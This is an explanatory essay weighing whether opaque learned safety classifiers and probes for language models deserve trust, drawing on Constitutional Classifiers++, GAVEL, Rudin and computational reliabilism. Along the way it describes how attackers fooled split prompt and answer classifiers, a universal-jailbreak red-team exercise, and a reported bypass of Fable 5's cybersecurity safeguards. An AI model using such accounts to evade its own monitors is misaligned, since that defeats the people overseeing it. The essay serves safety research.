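# Should AI safety mechanisms be trusted when nobody understands how they work?

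## What an opaque safety mechanism is

A learned safety mechanism is a program that guards an AI system and is trained on examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, rely on these mechanisms to block requests for help with weapons or computer break-ins and to detect when a model misbehaves. The people who build one can describe how they trained it and count its mistakes on examples they have checked, but they generally cannot name the feature of a text that triggers it. A mechanism is opaque when nobody, including its designer, can say why it gives the outputs it does.

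People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an opaque mechanism deserves trust. Some would trust only mechanisms that people can inspect and understand. Others would trust a mechanism that has passed enough hard tests, much as people can trust a drug before anyone knows how it works. A third group wants guarantees that hold regardless of what happens inside the mechanism.

Most learned safety mechanisms are classifiers. A classifier scores how strongly a text resembles some category, such as help with making a nerve agent. A linear probe is a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Developers use the word "monitor" more loosely, for anything that watches a model's conduct and flags what looks bad. OpenAI, for example, runs a monitor for misaligned behavior whenever its model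 GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that Anthropic has used since June 2026, in which Claude grades the safety of each conversation right after replying. On the model Claude Fable 5, these grades caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, also a learned mechanism, had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

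### From written rules to a list of numbers

Written rules play a part in making these mechanisms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of principles that defines allowed and forbidden content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, the developers generate many artificial prompts and answers of both kinds. They translate some into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They then train classifiers on all of these, along with a set of harmless questions from a contractor. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its scores match the labels on the examples, so the constitution's rules affect the classifier only through those examples.

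In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this system. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and attackers had found ways to make each look innocent when read alone. The new version reads the answer together with the prompt, which made it harder to fool but required 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, the team split the work into two stages.

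The first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scores every exchange while the model is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second stage, where a separate classifier, adapted from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text itself. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). In a month-long trial on real traffic that began on December 1, 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

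The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway. The formula is short:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The expression w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant *b* shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the resulting total *z* into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

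In an example with invented numbers, a model has only three activations, the weights are 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and *b* is −1.5. For one exchange, the activations are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, and the sigmoid converts this to a probability of about 0.73. A second exchange, with activations 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0, gives a total of 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.6 and a probability of about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the system escalates only the first exchange.

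In the second stage, suppose the separate classifier gives the first exchange a raw total of −2.0, which means it rates the text as harmless. The combined total is 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × (−2.0) = −0.35, which the sigmoid turns into 0.41. If the threshold for blocking is also 0.5, the answer goes through.

The real probe scores the exchange at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system averages the scores over neighboring tokens so that a single odd score cannot trigger the alarm. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score partway through, and a harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count errors most heavily at the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, which lets it rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They decide how to score the probe's mistakes, but leave the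 training process to determine what the probe should respond to in the activations.

### What the weights track

Anyone can check the sums above by hand, and a computer can check the real ones, but that doesn't explain what the first weight, 1.2, is for. It multiplies the first activation, which has no label. That activation might rise when a text discusses toxic chemistry, when it is laid out like a laboratory protocol, or when it uses a phrase that was common in the artificial training examples of harm. If all three appeared together in the training data, a probe that relied on any one of them would have scored well there, and the difference would show only on an exchange that had some of these features but not others.

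A real probe has far more than three weights. In the example Cunningham and colleagues use to calculate how much compute a probe needs, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe that reads all of them has about 188,000 weights. They found that the probe did worse when it read fewer layers, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't explain what any layer contributes.

Their paper offers only a correlation to explain what the probe detects. On a set of attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The team infers that the probe "appears to leverage signals that complement" the classifiers' own. This inference is reasonable and gives a practical reason to combine the two, but it doesn't identify the signals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*,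 a plainer account for general readers, likens the probe's readings to "gut intuitions" and says the probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't." The comparison is apt in one respect, because people often can't explain their gut intuitions either.

The training history puts a further step between the written rules and the weights. For the version of the probe that the team analyzed most closely, the labels came from another classifier, so the probe was learning to imitate a mechanism that was itself opaque. (Labels taken directly from the artificial examples worked about as well.)

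The two-stage design is now in wide use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate trained model then scores the escalated conversation, and the system combines this score with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its November announcement of the next version, Anthropic says Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what allow it to offer the model to everyone.

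### Four things that may be unknown

A mechanism can be "not understood" in several senses, and an argument about one sense may not apply to the others.

The training recipe is the best-known aspect of Constitutional Classifiers++. Its designers know the whole recipe and have published much of it, including the formulas and the main settings. They also have the weights but have not released them.

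The reason for a single decision is harder to give. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, and a less capable model answered some people who wanted help reading their lab results. For any one of those requests, the company could have reported that the score was over the threshold and that it had drawn the forbidden area very wide. It could not have explained how the classifier came to place that particular question inside the area. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff fixed the problem: they rewrote the constitution, produced new training data from it, retrained the classifier and checked that the result still caught harmful content. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Nobody corrected a mistaken rule inside the classifier, because it holds no rules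 in a form that a person could correct.

Finally, a designer who knows the recipe and holds every weight may still not know the conditions under which a mechanism fails, and may learn of a gap from somebody else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a case. Within days of the model's release, researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government placed the model under export controls. Anthropic suspended it for all users. By the end of the month, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic maintains that the gap was minor because it exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do as well.

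### Opacity and obscurity

Opacity is easy to confuse with obscurity, which means the designer knows how a mechanism works but doesn't tell outsiders. The table sorts cases by who knows how the mechanism works.

| | Known to outsiders | Unknown to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the designer** | Open design: a published cipher such as AES, where only the key is secret | Obscurity: a classified military cipher, or a filter that runs on an unpublished list of banned words |
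| **Unknown to the designer** | No clear example for a whole mechanism; for a single way of failing, the gap in Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers found | Opacity: what the weights of the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe track |

A mechanism can be both obscure and opaque. Anthropic keeps the probe's weights from outsiders, which makes the probe obscure, and does not know what those weights track, which makes it opaque. Either condition could end without the other, since Anthropic could publish the weights without understanding them, or work out what they track and tell nobody.

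The standard objection to obscurity comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires a system to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon put it more briefly in 1949 as "the enemy knows the system." The reasoning is that a key is short and quick to change, while a design is known to many people and slow to replace once it leaks.

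It is not obvious how to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to a learned mechanism, because it has no separate key. The weights are secret, but they are the mechanism itself, and changing them means retraining it. Kerckhoffs was also writing for people who understood their own ciphers. His principle forbids designers from relying on an enemy's ignorance of the mechanism, but it gives no guidance to designers who don't understand the mechanism themselves.

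### Attackers and tests

How much an attacker knows depends partly on access. A person with black-box access, such as an ordinary chatbot customer, sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal states. Anthropic has white-box access to its own probe, including every number that goes into every score, so the probe's opacity does not come from a lack of access.

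Attackers also differ in whether they adapt to the particular defense they face. An adaptive attacker might note which attempts the defense blocks and then try something else. Attackers can adapt without white-box access, though seeing the weights can help them do it faster.

A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues used one to compare designs for their probe. It consisted of about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the team excluded anyone whose attempts had been used to train the classifiers. A static test is easy to repeat and runs every design against the same attacks, but none of those attacks were devised with the new defense in mind.

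The team also tested the finished system by red-teaming, which means paying or assigning people to attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Participants had black-box access, could adapt their attacks as much as they liked, and were offered rewards of up to $35,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a guarded model to answer most forbidden questions in a subject area. They were given eight such questions, and in about 1,700 hours nobody found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight.

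### Trust for a stated job

In this report, trusting a mechanism means relying on it, with good reason, for a stated job without checking each of its decisions. The definition includes the job because an error rate that is excellent for one purpose can be far too high for another.

Developers can say what a safety mechanism should do even when they cannot explain how it works. For example, Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow. It has four categories, ranging from prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, to benign use, such as debugging. Anthropic describes this as the classifiers' "current intended behavior". The list doesn't show whether training produced that behavior, but outsiders can compare what the classifiers actually do against it.

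Most users would be satisfied with a filter for spam or crude language that missed one item in a hundred. The same miss rate would be much more dangerous in the last barrier between a capable model and somebody who wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Assuming independence also understates the risk, since an adaptive attacker learns from earlier attempts.

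A classifier is seldom the only defense. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse, controls who has access, and reviews conversations afterwards. But if the model fails to refuse, the classifier may be the only thing that can stop the answer from reaching the user, because the review happens after the answer has been delivered.

The two jobs also differ in how many false alarms are acceptable. A spam filter that hid one in ten genuine messages would soon lose its users. For the last barrier, a developer may accept many false alarms so that it misses less, as Anthropic deliberately does. It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin," and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A designer who cannot tell exactly where a mechanism will go wrong can still adjust the threshold so that it misses less,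 but it will then block more people with harmless questions.

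## The case for trusting only what can be inspected

Most computer security experts now believe that a safeguard is stronger when outsiders can examine how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain why in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* and ask what AI developers could learn from this. They discuss openness about AI in general and do not claim that people must understand a mechanism before relying on it, but their arguments offer a starting point for that stricter view.

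They concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder. If engineers use the best protections they know and then keep the design to themselves, an attacker has to work out what they built before looking for weaknesses in it. Hall and colleagues object to relying on this, for two reasons. Secrecy is a risky main defense, and it can give the people behind it a false sense of security. Decades of experience also suggest that secrecy indirectly makes designs weaker. (Their word for this secrecy is "opacity", but they mean obscurity.)

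The indirect harm is clearest when somebody already knows about a flaw. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that a hidden flaw is less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. Their extreme case is a weakness in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Attackers knew about it long before most defenders did, and this probably delayed the cryptographic protections it needed.

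### Three reasons for openness

When security engineers build a system, they usually write a threat model that lists what the system protects, against which threats and under what conditions. They also list what it does not protect, which Hall and colleagues call negative guarantees. For a safety classifier, one negative guarantee might be that the developers trained it only on English and Spanish, so nobody should rely on it in Thai. Ideally the threat model is complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system covers it. Users who know the limits can plan for failures or choose another tool. If an assumption turns out to be false, engineers can quickly tell which systems depended on it. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have put more work into positive guarantees than into negative ones.

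Openness also lets more people look for mistakes. This is the "many eyes" argument, after Eric Raymond's remark that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The US standards agency NIST applies it when choosing new cryptographic methods. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* describes how entrants must publish their full designs and how NIST invites everyone to look for weaknesses before the methods go into wide use.

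The same paper gives an example from privacy research. Companies and governments used to publish records about people with the names removed. Some experts doubted that this protected anyone, but practices changed only after researchers showed they could identify people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. But the argument depends on people looking for flaws and on developers fixing them, and many AI companies' terms of service still forbid or discourage the search.

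The third reason is public trust. Most people will never read even an open design. They type card numbers into websites without knowing how encryption works, and an employer or a bank has often chosen the system for them. Police forces and welfare offices already use algorithms on people who cannot opt out. Hall and colleagues argue that the public therefore needs institutions that can vouch for a system, and that openness to experts helps make those institutions trustworthy. They expect companies to provide little of this unprompted, because customers seldom demand it.

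### From open to understood

These are reasons for letting outsiders examine a safeguard. The stricter view, that people must understand it, needs a longer argument:

1. Nobody knows how to build a perfect safeguard, so every safeguard has weaknesses that its designer missed.
2. Secrecy does not remove these weaknesses, and attackers may find them anyway.
3. Outsiders find many of them if they can examine the safeguard.
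4. A safeguard therefore deserves trust only if it is open to outside scrutiny.
5. Scrutiny requires understanding how the safeguard works.
6. A safeguard therefore deserves trust only if people understand how it works.

The first three steps follow Hall and colleagues closely. The fourth goes further than they do, since a company's own testers can also find weaknesses. But learned mechanisms cast the most doubt on the fifth step, the claim that scrutiny requires understanding.

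Several developers have published the weights of their safety classifiers, but this has not made the classifiers any less opaque. *CorrectGuard* (2026) shows how little the weights may matter to an outsider. Researchers trained models to predict when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong, using only the input and the verdict. They tested this on three classifiers with public weights, which stood in for closed products.

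The many-eyes argument holds up fairly well for a mechanism that is public but opaque. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several public safety classifiers on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard judged only 77% of these correctly, against 93% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. WildGuard's confidence scores were also less reliable than those of the paper's own classifier. The researchers could learn this without understanding how any of the classifiers worked. They did not strictly need the weights either, only permission to run unlimited prompts.

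Learned mechanisms are harder to repair than ordinary software. Someone who finds a bug in ordinary software can often point to the faulty line, and others can check the correction. Developers usually have to retrain a learned mechanism and test it again, and the new version may have new faults, such as the extra false alarms from Fable 5's retrained classifier.

This difficulty matters because attackers can inspect a published mechanism too. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. A later version of the argument was titled *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, with the qualification "in an ideal world". If he is right, openness favors defenders only when they have some other advantage, and quick, reliable repair is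 an obvious candidate. Publishing the weights of a mechanism that is hard to repair is therefore less likely to favor defenders than publishing the code of an ordinary program.

Opacity makes a threat model harder to verify. The developers of an opaque classifier can still list the languages, subjects and kinds of attacker they do not claim to cover, but they cannot read the weights to find out where the classifier will fail within the area they do claim. They have to support those claims with tests or some kind of proof. An outsider who reads the threat model learns what the developers promise but cannot check those promises against the design.

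The argument from public trust does not require anyone to understand how a mechanism works. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* lists certification in civil engineering and extensive testing in biomedical science among the ways of earning public trust. A regulator could ask for similarly extensive testing of a safety classifier and publish the results. This would satisfy much of the demand for openness, but it would support the rival view that we should trust what has passed tests.

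### Why a safeguard might need reading

An older argument connects scrutiny to understanding. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in his lecture slides, *Principles*. One of them, open design, applies Kerckhoffs's principle to computers. Saltzer and Schroeder give three reasons for it: reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, skeptical users can check it for themselves, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they add that some people with military experience accept the principle but would still hide the design, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and getting caught more likely.

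Another of the eight principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that flaws in a safeguard do not show up in normal use, because ordinary users are not trying to get past it. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which is practical only if there is not much of it.

The strongest reason to want understanding as well as openness is that a safeguard has to prevent every unauthorized action, while testers can try only some of them. A person who has read and understood all of a small program can rule out some kinds of failure that no tester has thought to test for.

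Papernot (2018), then at Google Brain, applied these principles to machine learning in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. He concluded that keeping a model secret gains little, because an insider may leak it or an attacker may learn to imitate it from its answers. He was less hopeful about keeping the mechanism simple. Many security problems in machine learning come from the training methods, which rely on the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in training. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption, and a small addition to the model seldom fixes the problem.

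The linear probe described earlier shows that even a simple mechanism is readable only if its parts mean something to the reader. The probe's formula fits on one line, but nobody can read it in the way Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, because the activations it adds up have no names.

### Models made to be read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for models that people can inspect. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should use models they can understand whenever a decision can do serious harm. She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for people to understand or if it is proprietary.

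Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin thinks people could probably read the formula if the company released it, so COMPAS is obscure but not opaque. She compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

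- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses;
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

For everybody else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar error rates.

No person wrote the three rules. An algorithm called CORELS found them by searching for the list with the lowest total cost:

cost = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

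The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. In an invented example, a three-rule list that gets 33% of cases wrong has a total penalty of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A twenty-rule list that gets 30% wrong has a total penalty of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list.

Rudin also rejects a popular compromise, in which developers keep the black box and train a second model to explain it. If the explanation always matched the black box, they would not need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and users cannot tell which. It may also reach the same answers in a different way. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a way to imitate a black-box classifier using concepts that people can name. Its impact statement includes a related warning that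 a faithful imitation may reproduce any misleading shortcut the original relies on without exposing it.

Looking inside can still reveal faults that an accuracy figure doesn't show. Rudin cites a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the equipment the hospital had used. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in a classifier for harmful content. The classifier's overall accuracy was high, but its predictions closely followed certain explicit words, and it had trouble with indirect abuse. The researchers found this with an after-the-fact explanation method of the kind Rudin distrusts, so her case against such methods may be too strong when the aim is to find faults rather than justify decisions.

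### Whether readable models do the job worse

Rudin calls the general trade-off between readability and accuracy a "myth." That trade-off is the basis of the usual objection to readable models, that understanding a safety classifier isn't worth missing more attacks. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

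She also gives a theoretical reason to expect that good readable models exist. When the data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well. The larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. This makes a readable model plausible but doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it.

Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of prior offenses. A safety classifier receives free text or unlabeled activations, so someone has to create meaningful features first. Image recognition raises the same problem, and there Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

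For language models, researchers have tried to create such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one recognizable concept. The results for detection have been disappointing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them on a wider range of detection tasks and found no consistent improvement over simpler methods.

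In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a complete safety filter from such features. Of the 8,192 features their autoencoder produced, they kept 134 that seemed to respond to meaningful subjects. They discarded 339 others that were active but responded mainly to things like punctuation and stock phrases. One of the discarded features fired on the word "here" in an opening the researchers had added to every prompt.

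The best version of the filter blocks a prompt if at least eight of the 134 features fire on the same word or piece of a word. It caught 79% of harmful prompts, against 39% for the small version of Llama Guard 3. But it also blocked 22% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard blocked none, so the comparison does not show which is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The test used only about 250 prompts of each kind. The features were also less readable than the rule suggests, because each of the 134 responded strongly to several categories of harm.

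Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) report better results in *GAVEL*. They chose 23 elements that people can name, such as making a threat or discussing taxes, trained a detector to recognize each one in a model's activations, and then wrote rules by hand. For example, the rule for tax scams fires when a conversation contains both a threat and a discussion of taxes.

They compared this readable system, GAVEL, with an opaque classifier trained to recognize each of nine kinds of misuse directly, and GAVEL was more accurate on these tests. The probability of scoring a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one averaged 0.99 for GAVEL and 0.97 for the classifier. On harmless conversations about related subjects, GAVEL raised false alarms in less than 1% of cases and the classifier in 7%.

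Outsiders can also read the rules and criticize them. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda fires whenever the model is creating content about electoral politics. A reader can ask whether it would also block an honest leaflet on how to register to vote. Nobody could spot a possible flaw like this in the opaque classifier by reading its weights.

However, a language model wrote most of the test conversations, and GAVEL did worse on some that were not built around its rules. It raised false alarms in 8.8% of the ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% of those from another. People can read GAVEL's rules, but the detectors beneath them are opaque. When the tax rule fires, a reviewer can see that the system detected a threat, and where, but not why, because the detector is itself a neural network.

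Attackers can read public rules too. Rudin answers this kind of worry by arguing that if people can cheat a system, its designer probably measured the wrong thing. People raise a well-designed credit score by becoming more creditworthy. Rozenfeld and colleagues similarly argue that a scammer who drops the threats to avoid the rule has a weaker scam. The argument is reasonable, but they leave such attacks to future work.

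Other developers have their classifiers write out reasons in plain language. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one that had the highest average score on classifying prompts among the models its developers compared. Written reasons therefore need not reduce accuracy, but they take time to produce. The classifier in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons within its activations rather than in text. It was slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out, and made routine decisions 13 to 16 times faster. Rudin's objection to explanations in general also applies to written reasons, since the text may not match the computation that produced the verdict.

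Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. GAVEL's results don't yet show that this rule applies to the classifiers that guard against weapons, because its tests covered scams, hateful content and similar misuse. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. A developer could follow the weaker rule now by testing its opaque classifier and a system like GAVEL on the same attacks and harmless traffic, then publishing the errors of both.

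## The case for trusting what has been tested

Rudin's weaker rule would have developers compare readable and opaque classifiers by counting their errors. On a rival view, enough evidence of this kind can also justify relying on a mechanism that nobody can read. The most detailed version of this view is computational reliabilism, which philosophers first developed for computer simulations.

### Opacity as a limit on people

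In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every part of it that matters for believing the result. He called it essentially opaque if the person could never know all those parts, given human limits. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a stronger category, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one could ever know in full.

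Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, read Humphreys's definition as a claim about justification. A person who could follow and check every step of a computation would have a complete argument for its result. A programmer who knows how a processor's circuits work can do this for a tiny program they wrote to print "hello world", but nobody can do it for a large simulation, because there are too many steps. If justification required checking every step, scientists would have no good reason to believe most of what they compute, so Durán and Formanek drop that requirement.

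The linear probe described earlier is opaque for a different reason. A person could work through its 188,000 weights in about 520 hours, at ten seconds per multiplication, and still not know what they track. Scientists usually know what each equation in a simulation is about, even if they can't check every step, so an argument that works for simulations may not apply to trained mechanisms.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

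Computational reliabilism adapts process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. On Goldman's view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a good machine, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck.

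Durán and Formanek apply this to computers, arguing that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone knows it. Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking the process reliable, and to defend the methods behind those reasons if challenged. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. The extra requirement suits safety work, because even if a classifier is reliable, a company has no grounds for deploying it until someone has evidence that it is.

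They name four sources of such evidence, the first of which is verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve, and validation means comparing its results with real-world measurements.

Robustness analysis means building several different models and seeing which results they share. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5–10% more of the population would fall ill. The researchers traced this gap to the second model's assumption that people mix evenly. The predicted timing is easier to believe because two such different models agreed on it.

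The third source is a history of success and failure, which shows what techniques have worked before. The fourth is expert knowledge, which helps people choose sensible assumptions and notice implausible results. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They rank verification and validation higher because these methods draw on mathematics.

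### From simulations to medicine

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medical AI. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that, if the system is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though nobody can explain how the system arrived at it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools would add much. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe the explanation, and the second program may be just as opaque. Rudin makes a similar criticism and concludes that people should avoid black boxes. Durán and Jongsma conclude instead that people should stop expecting transparency to solve the problem, although they still count it as one possible sign of reliability.

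They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. Similarly, a company with a reliable score from a safety classifier still has to decide whether to block the request, pass it to a weaker model or ask a person to review it.

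In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán restates the theory for machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups: technical performance, such as error rates; how well the system draws on established scientific knowledge; and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. He insists accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original score did not come from memorizing the photographs. Durán argues that the result still gives no reason to believe a particular person is a criminal, because the network had no connection to anything researchers know about the causes of crime.

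This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to apply. A safety classifier might likewise do well on tests by tracking the layout of harmful texts instead of their content. To rule that out, people would need to know something about what the classifier had learned, and computational reliabilism was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. They could get some of it without looking inside the classifier, for example by changing a text's layout and seeing whether the output changes, but only for features they thought to test.

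### Who answers for the system

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen objects in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) that science needs more than reliability. Koskinen starts from the fact that scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check. Many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because scientists can trust the people who did the work. Trust in this sense is more than the reliance a climber places on a rope, because only people can betray trust.

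Scientists also use instruments they don't understand. On the usual account, this is acceptable because someone else understands them and can take responsibility for how they work. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for a deep neural network. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but says they overlook the difference between trust and reliance.

In one of her examples, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly colored patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labeled a photograph of the scene as a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. Developers could take the weakness into account once they knew about it, but it was still not entirely clear why the attack worked.

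*Of opaque oracles* answers Koskinen with the case of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The paper argues that scientists who use an opaque system need convincing evidence that it is reliable for the task, and must be able to trust the researchers who collected that evidence. They do not need to trust that anyone understands everything the system has learned. People can still be held responsible for the tests, though not for the network's inner workings.

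*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) uses AlphaFold to question whether knowledge has to be transparent at all. It presents three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- A prediction alone is not scientific knowledge unless it can be derived from established principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

The paper defends the first two, which means giving up the third.

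The reply to Koskinen refutes the claim that nobody can be responsible for an opaque system. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works. Similarly, a company can be responsible for choosing a classifier, testing it and deciding when to withdraw it. But Koskinen's worry still applies to weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Evaluators can vouch for the tests they ran, but an ordinary test of an image classifier would not have included the toaster patch.

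### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what could justify relying on deep learning and compares it with the instruments and experts scientists already rely on. Some instruments work through a physical process. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, but light passed through the glass in the same way every time. Other instruments, such as simulations, follow procedures based on principles that people know and can defend. Experts, unlike instruments, can give reasons for what they say.

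Deep learning fits none of these descriptions. No physical process ties a network's output to the world the way heat makes mercury expand. Nobody knows which principles a trained network applies, or whether it applies any that people could state. It also isn't an expert whose reasons and honesty others can assess.

That leaves the network's past success, which Duede considers insufficient on its own. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also common enough that even a large test will miss many of them. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but says they need a new kind of justification.

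Computational reliabilism never relied on test scores alone. But Duede's comparison with simulations raises a problem for its other sources of evidence too, since Durán and Formanek chose those sources for programs whose principles people knew.

### The four sources applied to a safety classifier

Engineers can only partly verify Constitutional Classifiers++. They can check that its software multiplies the right numbers and applies the right threshold, but not that its weights correctly implement the constitution, because nobody has worked out what the constitution's rules would look like as weights. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on validation, which means running the classifier on examples that people have labeled and counting the mistakes. They can learn a good deal from this as long as the labels are right and later requests resemble the examples.

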